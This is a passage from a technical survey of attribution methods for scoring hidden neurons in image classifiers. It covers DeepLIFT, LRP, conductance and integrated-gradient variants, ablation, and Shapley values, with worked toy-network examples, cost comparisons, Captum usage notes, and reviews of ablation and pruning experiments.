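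The objection applies less broadly to hidden neurons. Two networks can be compared neuron by neuron only if they share the layer in question, so only the computation from that layer to the logit matters. If only a linear layer lies above, DeepLIFT's score is the weight times the difference from the reference, and the implementation can hardly affect that score. In lower layers, the scores may depend on architectural details that don't affect the prediction.

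### Use on hidden layers

DeepLIFT's developers suggest scoring a higher convolutional layer instead of the pixels for some image tasks, because the results may be better. Captum has a separate function for hidden layers, LayerDeepLift. In practice, using DeepLIFT usually means using the Rescale rule. Captum supports only that rule, according to its *DeepLift* documentation, and DeepSHAP's software doesn't include RevealCancel either. Ancona and colleagues found that their gradient-based version of DeepLIFT violates completeness in networks that multiply activations together. For such networks, the Kundaje Lab recommends DeepSHAP, which has a rule for products that preserves the total.

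*Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) treats DeepLIFT as an efficient way to approximate Shapley values for GradCAM-style heatmaps. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026) computes DeepLIFT scores for concepts in the layer just before the final linear layer, then traces them back to the image.

*Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (Herdt and Otero Baguer, 2025) uses DeepLIFT to identify the concepts a classifier uses to recognize a class. The method takes up to 60 images that the network assigns to the class and scores the activations of a hidden layer by their relevance to the class logit, with a white image as the reference. To reduce noise, it averages the scores over 20 noisy copies of each image, as in SmoothGrad. It then averages over the channels to get one score per position, sets the activations at positions with negative scores to zero and multiplies the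 rest by the score at their position. Non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates the activations as sums of a few recurring patterns, then extracts six concepts. Each concept is illustrated with small crops from other images.

To test the concepts, they joined the best crop for each of the six into one picture and checked whether the network assigned it to the class. For ResNet-50 and its last convolutional layer, this worked for 94.1% of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. It worked for 71.0% when they used only crops from images that the network had assigned to other classes. For example, one picture that the network classified as a basketball combined crops from photos it had labelled as a balloon, a racket, two volleyballs, a wooden spoon and a rugby ball. In an earlier layer the figures were 56.3% and 30.0%, though the crops were also much smaller.

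Similar classes can have almost the same concepts, so to compare two classes, Herdt and Otero Baguer keep only the positions with high DeepLIFT scores and train a linear classifier to separate the two classes' activations. They then extract concepts from the activations on one side of the boundary. In a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks, the concepts that favoured "Alaskan malamute" over "Siberian husky" included grass and the tops of human heads.

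They checked this by pasting a person into 60 images that the network had labelled as huskies. The average probability of "husky" fell from 0.377 to 0.265, and that of "malamute" rose from 0.203 to 0.265. Pasting in a black patch instead lowered both probabilities slightly, so covering part of the photo doesn't explain the shift. They also moved the hidden activations of one class across the boundary towards another. For 79.5% of the pairs they tried in this network, this changed the label and gave the new class an average probability of at least 0.1. The same was true of only 34.3% in the ordinary ResNet-50.

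These tests support the explanations as a whole more than DeepLIFT's part in them. Herdt and Otero Baguer did not repeat them with another scoring method, and averaging over channels discards the information about which channels mattered. The best results also came from the last convolutional layer, where only average pooling and a linear layer separate the neurons from the logit. Rescale has no ReLU to handle above that layer, so these results provide little evidence of how well DeepLIFT deals with saturation.

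## Where the methods give the same scores, and what each costs

When only average pooling and a linear layer lie above the scored neurons, several other methods give the same scores as DeepLIFT, and some of them require less computation. In lower layers, whether the scores match depends on the ReLUs and biases between the scored neurons and the output.

### Layers that feed the logit directly

Suppose that the logit is a weighted sum of the layer's activations:

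$$y_c = b_c + \sum_j w_j a_j$$

As in GradCAM's special case, the ablation score and the Shapley value of neuron $j$ both equal its term in the sum, $w_j a_j$. The gradient is $w_j$, so gradient × activation is also $w_j a_j$. LRP-0 starts with a relevance of $y_c$ and gives the neuron a fraction $w_j a_j / y_c$ of it, which is $w_j a_j$ unless the logit $y_c$ is exactly zero. DeepLIFT with a zero reference multiplies the weight by the activation, so it gives $w_j a_j$ too.

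Saliency and the z⁺ rule give different scores from the other methods. Saliency gives $|w_j|$. If two neurons contribute 3 and −1 to a logit of 2, the z⁺ rule gives them 2 and 0.

The choice of reference changes the score even in this simple case. If a neuron has a weight of 2, an activation of 3 on the image and an activation of 1 on a black image, DeepLIFT with the black reference gives it a score of 2 × (3 − 1) = 4, while gradient × activation gives it 2 × 3 = 6. Ablation gives 4 if the replacement value is 1 and 6 if it is 0.

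*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel et al., 2023) reaches a related result for concepts, which are recurring patterns of activation across many neurons. It treats the importance of a concept as an attribution problem and shows that optimal methods exist when the network is split at its penultimate layer. *ConSim* (2025), which tests how well concept-based explanations help predict a classifier's outputs, relies on this theorem. It uses gradient × input because that method is optimal in this setting, simple and efficient.

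### Why LRP-0 equals gradient × activation

With ReLUs between the layer and the logit, ablation no longer has to match the other scores, but LRP-0 and gradient × activation still match each other. The proof works down from the output. Let $g_k$ be the derivative of the target logit with respect to $a_k$, and suppose that the two methods agree in the layer above, so $R_k = a_k g_k$. LRP-0 then gives neuron $j$

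$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k}\, a_k g_k = a_j \sum_k w_{jk}\, \frac{a_k}{z_k}\, g_k$$

The chain rule gives its gradient as

$$g_j = \sum_k w_{jk}\, f'(z_k)\, g_k$$

where $f$ is the activation function. The two sums are equal if $a_k / z_k = f'(z_k)$, meaning that the function's output divided by its input equals its slope. For a ReLU, both are 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is not. At the logit itself the relevance is $y_c$ and the gradient is 1, so the methods agree there, and the agreement carries down layer by layer. Max pooling preserves it, because both methods send everything to the neuron with the highest activation.

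This equality holds even when the network has biases, because they are part of $z_k$ and LRP-0 assigns them their share of the relevance. But ε has to be negligible, since it shrinks the scores.

Ancona and colleagues proved a more general version. For any activation function, LRP-ε is the activation multiplied by a modified gradient, in which the ratio $f(z)/z$ replaces the slope of each nonlinear step. Gibaru and Nyiri confirmed the ReLU case in 2026 for every neuron in any feed-forward network of linear, ReLU and max-pooling units, including networks with skip connections. Their result also requires that no linear neuron's inputs cancel exactly. If a skip connection contributes 3 and its block contributes −3, the sum is 0 and LRP-0 has no relevance to divide, but the gradient still passes through. Exact cancellation is unlikely in a trained network.

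For other activation functions, such as GELU, the ratio and the slope can be very different. For tanh at an input of 2, the ratio is 0.48 and the slope is 0.07. The difference can be much larger for softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, because its output at zero is about 0.69. At an input of 0.01, its slope is 0.50 but the ratio is about 70. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP-ε failed to produce meaningful scores with softplus and sigmoid, and they suspect that these large ratios concentrate the relevance on a few features.

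### When DeepLIFT joins them

DeepLIFT's Rescale rule uses the ratio $(f(z) - f(z^0))/(z - z^0)$. This reduces to LRP's ratio $f(z)/z$ if both the sum $z^0$ and the output $f(z^0)$ are zero on the reference. Ancona and colleagues therefore require a zero reference, no biases and an activation function with $f(0) = 0$ for the two methods to match. Under these conditions, DeepLIFT gives the same scores as LRP-0 with either tanh or ReLU. Gradient × activation also gives these scores with ReLU, but not with tanh.

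The conditions are slightly weaker for hidden neurons. The layers above the scored layer must have no biases, but the layers below can have them as long as the scored layer is zero on the reference. In the toy network, only the constant 1 inside $h_2$ prevents the methods from agreeing. Without it, $h_2$ would be ReLU(−B − C), which is always zero, and Rescale would give 3, 1 and −2 like the others. Most trained classifiers have biases or batch normalization, so this equivalence rarely holds exactly except near the output.

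### Integrated gradients and conductance

Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, moves the input along a straight line from the reference $x'$ to the image $x$ and averages the gradient on the way. The score of pixel $i$ is

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial y_c\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

If the reference is black, α sets the brightness of the photo. The scores are complete because the small changes in the logit along the line add up to its total change.

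Dhamdhere and colleagues extended this to hidden neurons. A pixel affects the logit through many neurons, and conductance counts only the part that flows through neuron $j$:

$$\text{Cond}_j = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial a_j}\, \frac{\partial a_j}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Computing this formula directly requires the derivative of every hidden neuron with respect to every pixel at every step. Dhamdhere and colleagues had to add several gradient operations to TensorFlow, and they limited one experiment to 100 images because their code scaled badly.

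In 2018 Shrikumar and colleagues showed that the sum over pixels is unnecessary. On the straight line, $x_i - x'_i$ is the rate at which pixel $i$ changes with α. Moving the sum inside the integral gives

$$\text{Cond}_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial a_j} \left( \sum_i \frac{\partial a_j}{\partial x_i}\, \frac{dx_i}{d\alpha} \right) d\alpha$$

By the chain rule, the bracket is the rate at which the neuron's own activation changes. Therefore

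$$\text{Cond}_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial a_j}\, \frac{da_j}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha$$

The formula no longer contains any pixels. Conductance is a path integral over the hidden layer, along the path the activations take as the image brightens. It is complete because the scores of all neurons in the layer add up to the integral of $dy_c/d\alpha$, which is the difference between the logit on the image and the logit on the reference.

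In practice one takes $n$ steps and adds up

$$\text{Cond}_j \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial a_j}\big(x^{(i)}\big)\, \Big[ a_j\big(x^{(i)}\big) - a_j\big(x^{(i-1)}\big) \Big]$$

where $x^{(i)}$ is the input after $i$ steps. With a single step, this is the gradient on the image times the neuron's difference from the reference. Gradient × activation is therefore the crudest possible estimate of conductance with a zero reference.

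Suppose that A, B and C rise in proportion from 0 to 3, 1 and 2 as the toy image brightens. The sum inside $h_1$ is 2α, so $h_1$ is active throughout. The sum inside $h_2$ is 1 − 3α, so $h_2$ is active only for the first third of the path. The gradients of B and C are 3 and 1 during that third and 1 and −1 afterwards, so they average 5/3 and −1/3. A's gradient is always 1. Multiplying each neuron's average gradient by its final value gives conductances of 3, 5/3 and −2/3, which match the scores from DeepLIFT's Rescale rule.

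With ten steps, the formula gives 3, 1.6 and −0.8, which add up to 3.8 instead of 4. The missing 0.2 measures the numerical error, and it is easy to check on a real network because the correct total is always known.

The match with Rescale is exact because only one layer of ReLUs lies above A, B and C, and the inputs to those ReLUs change at a constant rate along the path. Each ReLU's average slope is then its change in output divided by its change in input, which is Rescale's multiplier. With more layers of ReLUs, the scores can differ because Rescale multiplies the average slopes together, while conductance averages the product of the slopes. Ancona and colleagues nevertheless found that Rescale was usually a good approximation of integrated gradients, especially in simple models.

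### Several versions under one name

Conductance can differ from Rescale even in the toy network, because conductance depends on the activations between the reference and the image, while Rescale uses only those at the two ends. Suppose C has a higher threshold, so it stays at 0 until the image reaches half its brightness and then rises to 2, while A and B rise steadily as before. Then $h_2$ stays active until α = 0.6. Most of C's rise comes after that, when C lowers the logit, so its conductance falls to −1.2. Rescale still gives −2/3.

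A neuron can have a nonzero conductance without firing on either the image or the reference. For example, if its activation rises from 0 to 2 in the first half of the path, where its gradient is 1, and falls back to 0 in the second half, where its gradient is 0, its conductance is 2. This value is correct for the path, but it is an odd measure of how much the neuron mattered on the image.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, note that researchers now use several versions of integrated gradients for hidden units. They consider conductance arguably the most principled, but recent benchmarks don't use it. One alternative, IG-inputs, also brightens the input gradually. It averages the neuron's gradient over the path and multiplies by the neuron's total change, so it ignores when along the path the neuron changed. This is a reasonable approximation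 if the activation changes at a steady rate.

Another alternative, IG-activations, changes the hidden activations directly and leaves the input alone. In Arora and colleagues' formula, only the scored neuron moves from its reference value to its actual value. The integral of a derivative is the total change, so with enough steps the result equals the ablation score. Moving the whole layer in a straight line gives a different result. The table shows all four versions for the toy network with the late-firing C.

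| Version | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 3 | 2.2 | −1.2 | 4 |
| IG-inputs | 3 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 5.6 |
| Straight line, whole layer | 3 | 5/3 | −2/3 | 4 |
| Straight line, one neuron at a time | 2 | 1 | −2 | 1 |

The sign of C's score depends on which version of integrated gradients is used. Only conductance and the version that follows a straight line through the whole layer are complete. A paper that reports "integrated gradients" for hidden neurons should therefore give the formula.

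Internal influence, an older score, also averages the gradient over the path but doesn't multiply it by any activation. Here it gives 1, 2.2 and 0.2. Dhamdhere and colleagues show that its sign can be wrong. If a neuron's activation falls from 0 to −1 and the output equals that activation, the neuron's internal influence is +1, although the neuron lowered the output by 1.

### Every score for the toy network

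Most of these methods multiply a neuron's activation by a slope, and differ in where they measure the slope. Gradient × activation measures it on the image. Ancona and colleagues note that the occlusion score equals the activation times the average slope as that one neuron falls to zero. When A falls from 3 to 0 in the original toy network, the slope is 1 until A reaches 1 and 0 after that. The average is 2/3, so the occlusion score is 3 × 2/3 = 2. The methods agree whenever the slope is the same everywhere they measure it.

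The next table collects the scores for the original toy network, with a reference of zero and all three activations rising in proportion.

| Method | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| GradCAM weight | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Gradient × activation, GradCAM contribution, LRP-0 | 3 | 1 | −2 | 2 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 0.5 | 2.4 | 0.8 | −1.6 | 1.6 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 2 | 2/3 | −2/3 | 2 |
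| LRP with z⁺, Deep Taylor Decomposition | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Ablation to zero | 2 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Shapley values | 7/3 | 11/6 | −1/6 | 4 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale), conductance | 3 | 5/3 | −2/3 | 4 |
| DeepLIFT (RevealCancel) | 9/4 | 17/12 | 1/3 | 4 |

No method ranks another neuron above A except saliency and the GradCAM weight, which ignore activations. The other methods disagree about C, which by absolute size ranks ahead of B under gradient × activation and ablation, but behind B under Rescale and Shapley values. In this example, these methods are interchangeable for finding the top neuron, but not for finding evidence against the class.

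In *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) trace such disagreements to how each method handles interactions between features. They rewrite fourteen attribution methods as ways of dividing up a Taylor expansion that goes beyond the first order. A term that involves a single feature clearly belongs to that feature, and they argue that a term involving several features should be divided among exactly those features.

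To see the difference, suppose the output is P × Q, with P = 3, Q = 2 and a reference of zero. Expanding around the image splits the output of 6 into 6 for P, 6 for Q and −6 for their interaction. Gradient × activation and ablation both leave out the interaction and give each neuron 6, or 12 in total. Integrated gradients and Shapley values divide the −6 equally, so each neuron gets 3. Taylor expansions beyond the first order need a smooth function, so for ReLU networks Deng and colleagues must analyze a softplus version instead. Their framework is therefore better at explaining why methods differ than at giving exact scores for a ReLU classifier.

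### Counting passes

The methods differ much more in the computation they need than in most of their scores. A VGG-16 layer with 512 channels of 14 × 14 positions has 100,352 neurons. The table shows how many passes each method needs to score all of them for one image and one class. A partial pass starts at the scored layer, since the layers below it don't change.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
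|---|---|---|
| Saliency, gradient × activation, GradCAM | 1 | 1 |
| LRP | 1 | 1, with modified rules |
| DeepLIFT, one reference | 2 | 1, with modified rules |
| Conductance, 50 steps | 51 | 50 |
| Ablation, one channel at a time | 1 full, 512 partial | 0 |
| Ablation, one neuron at a time | 1 full, 100,352 partial | 0 |
| Shapley values, 100 sampled orders | 1 full, about 10 million partial | 0 |

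Partial passes can take much less computation than full ones. Only pooling and three fully connected layers follow VGG-16's last convolutional layer, and they account for about 0.8% of the network's multiplications. Ablating all 100,352 neurons in that convolutional layer, one at a time, therefore takes about as much arithmetic as 800 full forward passes. Doing the same two convolutional layers earlier, in a layer of the same size, takes as much as about 6,800 full passes. One can also skip every neuron that didn't fire, because setting it to zero changes nothing.

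Each ablation run produces the logits of all classes, so the same runs score every neuron in a layer for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, while a backward method needs a separate backward pass for each class. But a backward pass scores all the layers it goes through, whereas ablation needs new runs for each layer.

When two methods give the same scores, the slower one is unnecessary. ResNet-50's last convolutional layer has 2,048 channels of 7 × 7 positions, or 100,352 neurons, the same number as VGG-16's. In ResNet-50's layer, gradient × activation gives every ablation score exactly. It doesn't even need a backward pass, because each gradient is the channel's weight in the final layer divided by 49. In VGG-16, gradient methods only approximate the ablation scores.

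A compromise is to score every neuron with a backward method and ablate only the highest-ranked ones. This saves most of the computing time needed to ablate every neuron, but it can miss neurons in saturated parts of the network, which a gradient method may rank near the bottom. Conductance or DeepLIFT is a safer first step for those parts.

Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* lists the memory use of gradient methods and DeepLIFT as proportional to the number of images and features. For conductance, memory use also grows with the number of steps, and for ablation, with the number of ablated copies that run together. In both cases, processing fewer copies at a time saves memory but takes longer. Unlike ablation, backward methods also have to keep the activations of the layers above until the backward pass has used them.

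### Measured running times

Ancona and colleagues wrote in 2017 that methods which remove features one by one could take hours for a single image. In 2018, Shrikumar and colleagues timed several methods for scoring hidden neurons on a small handwritten-digit classifier in Google Colab.

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Conductance, 100 steps | 1,083 |
| Conductance, 10 steps | 564 |
| DeepLIFT, default rules | 15.3 |
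| DeepLIFT, Rescale only | 13.7 |
| Gradient × difference from reference | 13.8 |

DeepLIFT took hardly longer than a plain gradient, as the pass counts suggest. Conductance with only ten steps took almost 40 times as long as DeepLIFT, although it should take only about ten times as long, probably because of the code. Going from 10 to 100 steps added only 519 seconds, so if each step takes the same time, about 506 of the first 564 seconds had nothing to do with the number of steps. Shrikumar and colleagues acknowledge that better batching would help, since their code processed the steps for one image at a time. The times are now mainly of historical interest, but the formula the researchers tested is still the one to use.

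Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) timed several LRP rules on VGG-16 with a modest graphics card (an NVIDIA T1000). LRP-0 took 0.11 seconds per image, z⁺ took 0.16, and the corrected LRP-αβ rule with α = 2 and β = 1 took 0.26. Separating positive from negative contributions adds work in every layer. The slowest version of Sinkhorn relevance propagation took 93 seconds. These times are for going back to the pixels, so stopping at a hidden layer should be faster.

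A method that needs more computation isn't always more accurate. Arora and colleagues compared IG-activations with RelP, a relative of LRP, for finding the neurons that a language model needs to make verbs agree with their subjects. IG-activations used ten backward passes and RelP used one. RelP was better in almost all settings, and about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour almost perfectly. RelP treats parts of each nonlinear step as constants. For the activation function SiLU, which multiplies its input by a sigmoid, it holds the sigmoid fixed, so the slope becomes the output divided by the input, the same ratio that Ancona and colleagues found in LRP. This result comes from a language model, and there is less to gain in image classifiers with ordinary ReLUs, where the ratio already equals the slope.

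### Software

Gradient × activation needs no special software, because every deep learning library computes gradients. LRP-ε and Rescale are nearly as easy to implement, because they only require replacing the derivative of each activation function with a different slope. Ancona and colleagues do this for LRP-ε in a few lines of TensorFlow code. The z⁺ rule and RevealCancel need more work, because they treat positive and negative terms differently within each sum.

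Captum's *Layer Attribution* documents PyTorch classes for most of these scores. The class names begin with "Layer", and some default settings are unsuitable for scoring individual neurons or channels.

| Score | Captum class | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | LayerGradientXActivation | Turn off the multiplication by activations |
| Gradient × activation | LayerGradientXActivation | Works as it is |
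| GradCAM contribution | LayerGradCam | Turn off the sum over channels |
| LRP | LayerLRP | Choose a rule for each layer |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | LayerDeepLift | Check that it supports the activation functions |
| Conductance | LayerConductance | Choose the number of steps (50 by default) |
| Ablation | LayerFeatureAblation | Group the neurons of each channel if needed |

LayerGradCam sums over the channels by default, which gives a heatmap but loses each channel's score. With this sum turned off, it returns one map per channel, and summing the values in a channel's map gives its contribution $R_k$. LayerGradCam applies GradCAM's final ReLU only if the user asks for it, so it keeps negative contributions by default.

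LayerFeatureAblation removes neurons one at a time unless the user supplies a mask that groups them. If the mask groups all the neurons in a channel, each one receives the score of the whole group. Summing the scores over positions, as with other methods, would then give 196 times the correct result in a 14 × 14 layer. The function can process several ablations in one batch, but each batch runs through the whole model. To avoid recomputing the lower layers, one has to split the network and run the upper part separately.

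LayerLRP needs the most preparation, because the user may have to attach a rule to each layer. According to its documentation, the scores add up to one, not to the logit, so they need rescaling before they can be compared with another method's scores. LayerDeepLift supports a limited set of activation functions, and any other function needs an extra rule. Captum's comparison matrix lists no hidden-layer version of its Shapley value functions.

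DeepLIFT and conductance use an input of zeros as the reference if the user doesn't supply one. Many classifiers expect images with the average colour subtracted, and for these an input of zeros is a uniform image of that colour rather than black. Both functions can report how far the sum of the scores is from the correct total. For conductance, a large gap usually means that more steps are needed. For DeepLIFT, which doesn't use steps, it suggests that the software has mishandled a layer.

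## How well the scores predict the effect of removing neurons

When methods disagree about a neuron, one way to compare them is to remove neurons and see whose scores predicted the result. The simplest version adds up the scores of the removed neurons and compares the sum with the fall in the logit. In the toy network, there are three pairs to remove:

| Set to zero | Actual fall in y | Gradient × activation | LRP with z⁺ | DeepLIFT (Rescale) | Single ablations, added up |
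|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| A and C | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 7/3 | 0 |
| A and B | 2 | 4 | 2 | 14/3 | 3 |
| A, B and C | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

No method is correct for all three pairs. Rescale is correct for pairs B and C, gradient × activation for A and C, and z⁺ for A and B. The scores from removing one neuron at a time are wrong for every pair, although each is a measured effect.

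Over the three pairs, z⁺ has the smallest total error, 1, compared with 4 for both Rescale and gradient × activation. This is mainly because its scores have a lower total. Every neuron belongs to two of the three pairs, so a method's three predictions add up to twice its total score. For a complete method that is 2 × 4 = 8, while the actual falls add up to only 4, so its total error must be at least 4. The z⁺ scores add up to 2, so its predictions for the pairs have the correct total of 4, but it predicts only half of the fall when all three neurons are removed.

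Scores of 1, 1 and 0 would fit all three pairs exactly, but not A alone (2), C alone (−2) or all three together (4). No three numbers fit every combination, because the effect of removing several of these neurons together isn't the sum of their separate effects. Which method predicts best therefore depends partly on which neurons the experimenter removes together.

### Versions of the test

Researchers use several versions of this test. Some remove one neuron at a time and compute the correlation between scores and effects. The correlation ignores scale, so doubling every score doesn't change it. Others remove the $k$ highest-scoring neurons together and measure how far the logit or the accuracy falls, which tests only the ranking. Still others keep only the top $k$ neurons of a layer and set the rest to zero.

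In the toy network, gradient × activation ranks A and B highest. Removing them lowers $y$ from 2 to 0, and keeping only them raises it to 4, because C no longer lowers it. Activation alone ranks A and C highest. Removing those two lowers $y$ only to 1, and keeping only them also gives 1. Gradient × activation therefore does better on both the removing and keeping tests here.

The two versions can also disagree, because removing neurons tests whether they are necessary, while keeping only those neurons tests whether they are sufficient. If a layer contains two groups of neurons that can each produce the label alone, keeping either group preserves the label, but removing either one doesn't change it.

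### One filter at a time

In 2018, Dhamdhere and colleagues ran the best-known test of single neurons, treating each filter in GoogLeNet as one neuron. For each of 100 ImageNet images, they took the ten filters with the highest conductance (integrated gradients for hidden neurons), switched off each one separately and measured the fall in the top class's logit. They repeated this for three other scores.

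They also ran a test without ablation, training a simple classifier to tell five ImageNet classes apart using only a few high-scoring filters. The accuracies below are averages over four such tasks, where guessing would give 20%.

| Score | Correlation with ablation | Accuracy with 5 filters | Accuracy with 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 | 56.9% | 84.4% |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 68.9% | 87.8% |
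| Internal influence | 0.49 | 48.5% | 72.5% |
| Activation | 0.07 | 46.5% | 60.5% |

The correlation for activation is almost zero, which is good evidence that how strongly a neuron fires is different from how much it matters. The order of the top two scores is less informative. Dhamdhere and colleagues warn that removing filters one by one is "pretty much like computing a discrete gradient", so the test favours gradient × activation. They use the test mainly to separate the top two scores from the bottom two.

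There are other reasons not to read much into the gap between 0.92 and 0.79. GoogLeNet ends in global average pooling and a linear layer, so for filters in the last block, gradient × activation equals the ablation score exactly. Ablation also set the filters to zero, while conductance measures the change from a reference image, on which many filters may be active. Finally, the test covered only the ten filters that each method ranked highest. A saturated filter with a gradient of zero would never reach the top ten for gradient × activation, so overlooking it did not lower that method's result.

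The test with the small classifiers reverses the order of the top two methods. This test also has a weakness, because a filter can carry information about a class even if the network doesn't use that information. Still, conductance had its largest lead when the classifier could use only five filters, so conductance seems to pick out informative filters well.

A test that removed filters cumulatively also supports conductance. Removing filters in order of conductance changed the label after an average of 3.7 filters, and ten were enough for 97 of the 100 images. Removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the label of only five images. Dhamdhere and colleagues didn't run this comparison for gradient × activation, which is a stronger competitor than internal influence.

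### A tenth of a layer at once

Shrikumar and colleagues fixed several of these problems later in 2018. They used a small classifier for handwritten digits, with a black image as the reference. In each of the classifier's two convolutional layers, they picked the 10% of neurons whose activations differed most from their values on the reference, and set them all to their reference values at once. Every method was therefore tested on predicting the effect of removing the same neurons, and the replacement values came from the same reference as the scores.

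The output was the top logit minus the mean logit over all classes. The error was the absolute difference between the change in this output and the sum of the removed neurons' scores, averaged over images.

| Score | Error, first layer | Error, second layer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT, default rules | 422 | 146 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale only | 454 | 255 |
| Conductance, 10 steps | 458 | 256 |
| Conductance, 100 steps | 459 | 256 |
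| Gradient × difference from reference | 457 | 255 |

DeepLIFT's default rules, which use RevealCancel in the fully connected layers, reduced the error by 43% in the second layer and by 7% in the first. The other methods performed almost equally well. Completeness didn't help conductance or Rescale, because it guarantees that the scores add up to the right total only when the whole layer is removed. Taking 100 steps instead of 10 didn't help conductance either, so numerical error doesn't explain its result.

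Conductance tied with a plain gradient, which suggests that saturation had little effect on these predictions. Shrikumar and colleagues warn against expecting the same elsewhere and generally advise against the plain gradient method, because saturation can make its scores misleading. RevealCancel improves the treatment of positive and negative inputs to the same neuron, which seems to have mattered here, at least in the layers near the output.

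This is the clearest advantage for any method in a test of this kind, but it comes from one small network. The results also don't include the typical size of the change in output, so readers can rank the methods but can't tell whether an error of 146 is small. Even in the toy network, RevealCancel isn't consistently better than Rescale. When A and B are removed, it predicts a fall of 11/3, closer to the true value of 2 than Rescale's 14/3. But when B and C are removed, Rescale predicts the fall exactly, while RevealCancel predicts 7/4.

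### Removing the least relevant filters

Pruning with relevance scores removes the lowest-scoring filters to make a network smaller while trying to preserve its accuracy. Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues (2019) used LRP with the z⁺ rule for this in *Pruning by Explaining*. They ran LRP on a set of reference images, added up the relevance in each channel, removed the least relevant filters and repeated the process. They started each backward pass with a relevance of 1 instead of the logit, so every image counted equally and a negative logit couldn't reverse the signs of the scores.

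LRP has been compared with three common pruning criteria: the size of the weights, the size of the gradient, and the Taylor criterion. The Taylor criterion estimates, to first order, how much removing a neuron would change the training loss, much as gradient × activation does for a logit.

Their first experiments used small networks that sort points in a plane into two or four classes. Each network had 3,000 hidden neurons, and they removed 1,000 in one step without retraining. They repeated this 50 times with different reference points. LRP preserved accuracy on the training data better than the gradient and Taylor criteria in every setting, even when all of them used 200 reference points per class. Weight size did best with one reference point per class, but LRP did better than weight size with five or more.

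LRP's ranking of neurons also depended less on which reference points were drawn. With ten reference points per class, the sets of 250 neurons that LRP would keep longest overlapped by about 93% between two random draws. The overlap was 64–76% for the gradient and 46–51% for the Taylor criterion. This fits the result that z⁺ scores don't jump when a ReLU switches on or off.

LRP's steadiness doesn't mean that it found the only important neurons. In two of the three tasks, the 250 neurons that LRP would prune last overlapped by 8–9% with the 250 that weight size would prune last, and two random selections of 250 out of 3,000 would overlap by about 8%. Yet both criteria preserved the networks' decision boundaries well. When a network has this much redundancy, many different sets of neurons can preserve its decisions, so successful pruning shows that the removed neurons were dispensable as a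 group, not that each remaining neuron was essential.

Yeom and colleagues then pruned large ImageNet classifiers that they had adapted to smaller datasets, retraining them as they went. These are some of the test accuracies:

| Network, dataset and share of filters removed | Unpruned | Weight size | Taylor | Gradient | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, Scene 15, 55% | 88.6% | 82.1% | 83.0% | 82.7% | 84.0% |
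| VGG-16, Event 8, 55% | 96.0% | 90.2% | 91.8% | 90.6% | 93.3% |
| ResNet-50, Scene 15, 55% | 88.3% | 80.2% | 80.3% | 78.7% | 85.4% |
| ResNet-50, Event 8, 55% | 96.2% | 88.3% | 87.6% | 86.4% | 94.2% |

LRP's lead is modest on VGG-16 and larger on ResNet-50. Part of its lead over the Taylor and gradient criteria may arise because the comparison had every method remove the same number of filters, rather than leave networks that needed the same amount of computation. Networks pruned with LRP needed more computation than those pruned with these two criteria, though less than those pruned by weight size. On Scene 15, VGG-16 needed 6.9 billion multiplications and additions per image after pruning with LRP, and 4.7 billion after pruning with the Taylor criterion.

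Retraining also makes the scores harder to judge, because the remaining filters can learn to compensate for the removed ones. Pruning without retraining is therefore a better test. Yeom and colleagues report that LRP's advantage was clearest when they pruned without retraining and had only a few images of the new task.

z⁺ does well even though it ignores negative contributions, perhaps because ignoring them matters little for pruning. A channel that mostly counts against the correct class gets a low score and is removed early, which is often harmless or even useful. In the toy network, C has a z⁺ score of 0, and removing it raises the logit from 2 to 4.

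Removing B next is riskier. Its original score is only 0.5, but with C gone, B alone keeps $h_2$ at zero, so removing it lowers the logit from 4 to 1. Recalculating the scores after C's removal raises B's score to 1, still far below the actual fall of 3. *An accuracy-aware extension to LRP-based pruning for CNNs* (2025) points out that removing filters changes how relevance propagates, and criticizes earlier work for scoring each filter only once.

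The same paper describes LRP-ε as the rule widely considered effective for pruning. With a small ε, LRP-ε is almost identical to gradient × activation in a ReLU network, so Yeom and colleagues' finding that z⁺ outperforms gradients hasn't settled which rule is best for pruning. *C-SWAP* (2025), another explanation-based pruning method, cites a 2024 follow-up on optimizing attribution methods for pruning both convolutional networks and transformers. *Explainability-Inspired Layer-Wise Pruning of Deep Neural Networks for Efficient Object Detection* (2026) reports that earlier work found moderate pruning can make explanations clearer, while too much harms both the explanations and the accuracy.

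### Finding the channels behind a class

Newer methods look for small groups of channels that a class depends on, and test them by both removing and keeping them. *NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) starts at the logit of a class and works down through the layers. For each target neuron (a whole channel in a convolutional layer), it collects the 50 image patches that activate the target most. It then uses integrated gradients to score the channels in the layer below by their effect on the target, and keeps the few with the largest absolute scores. Those channels become the next targets.

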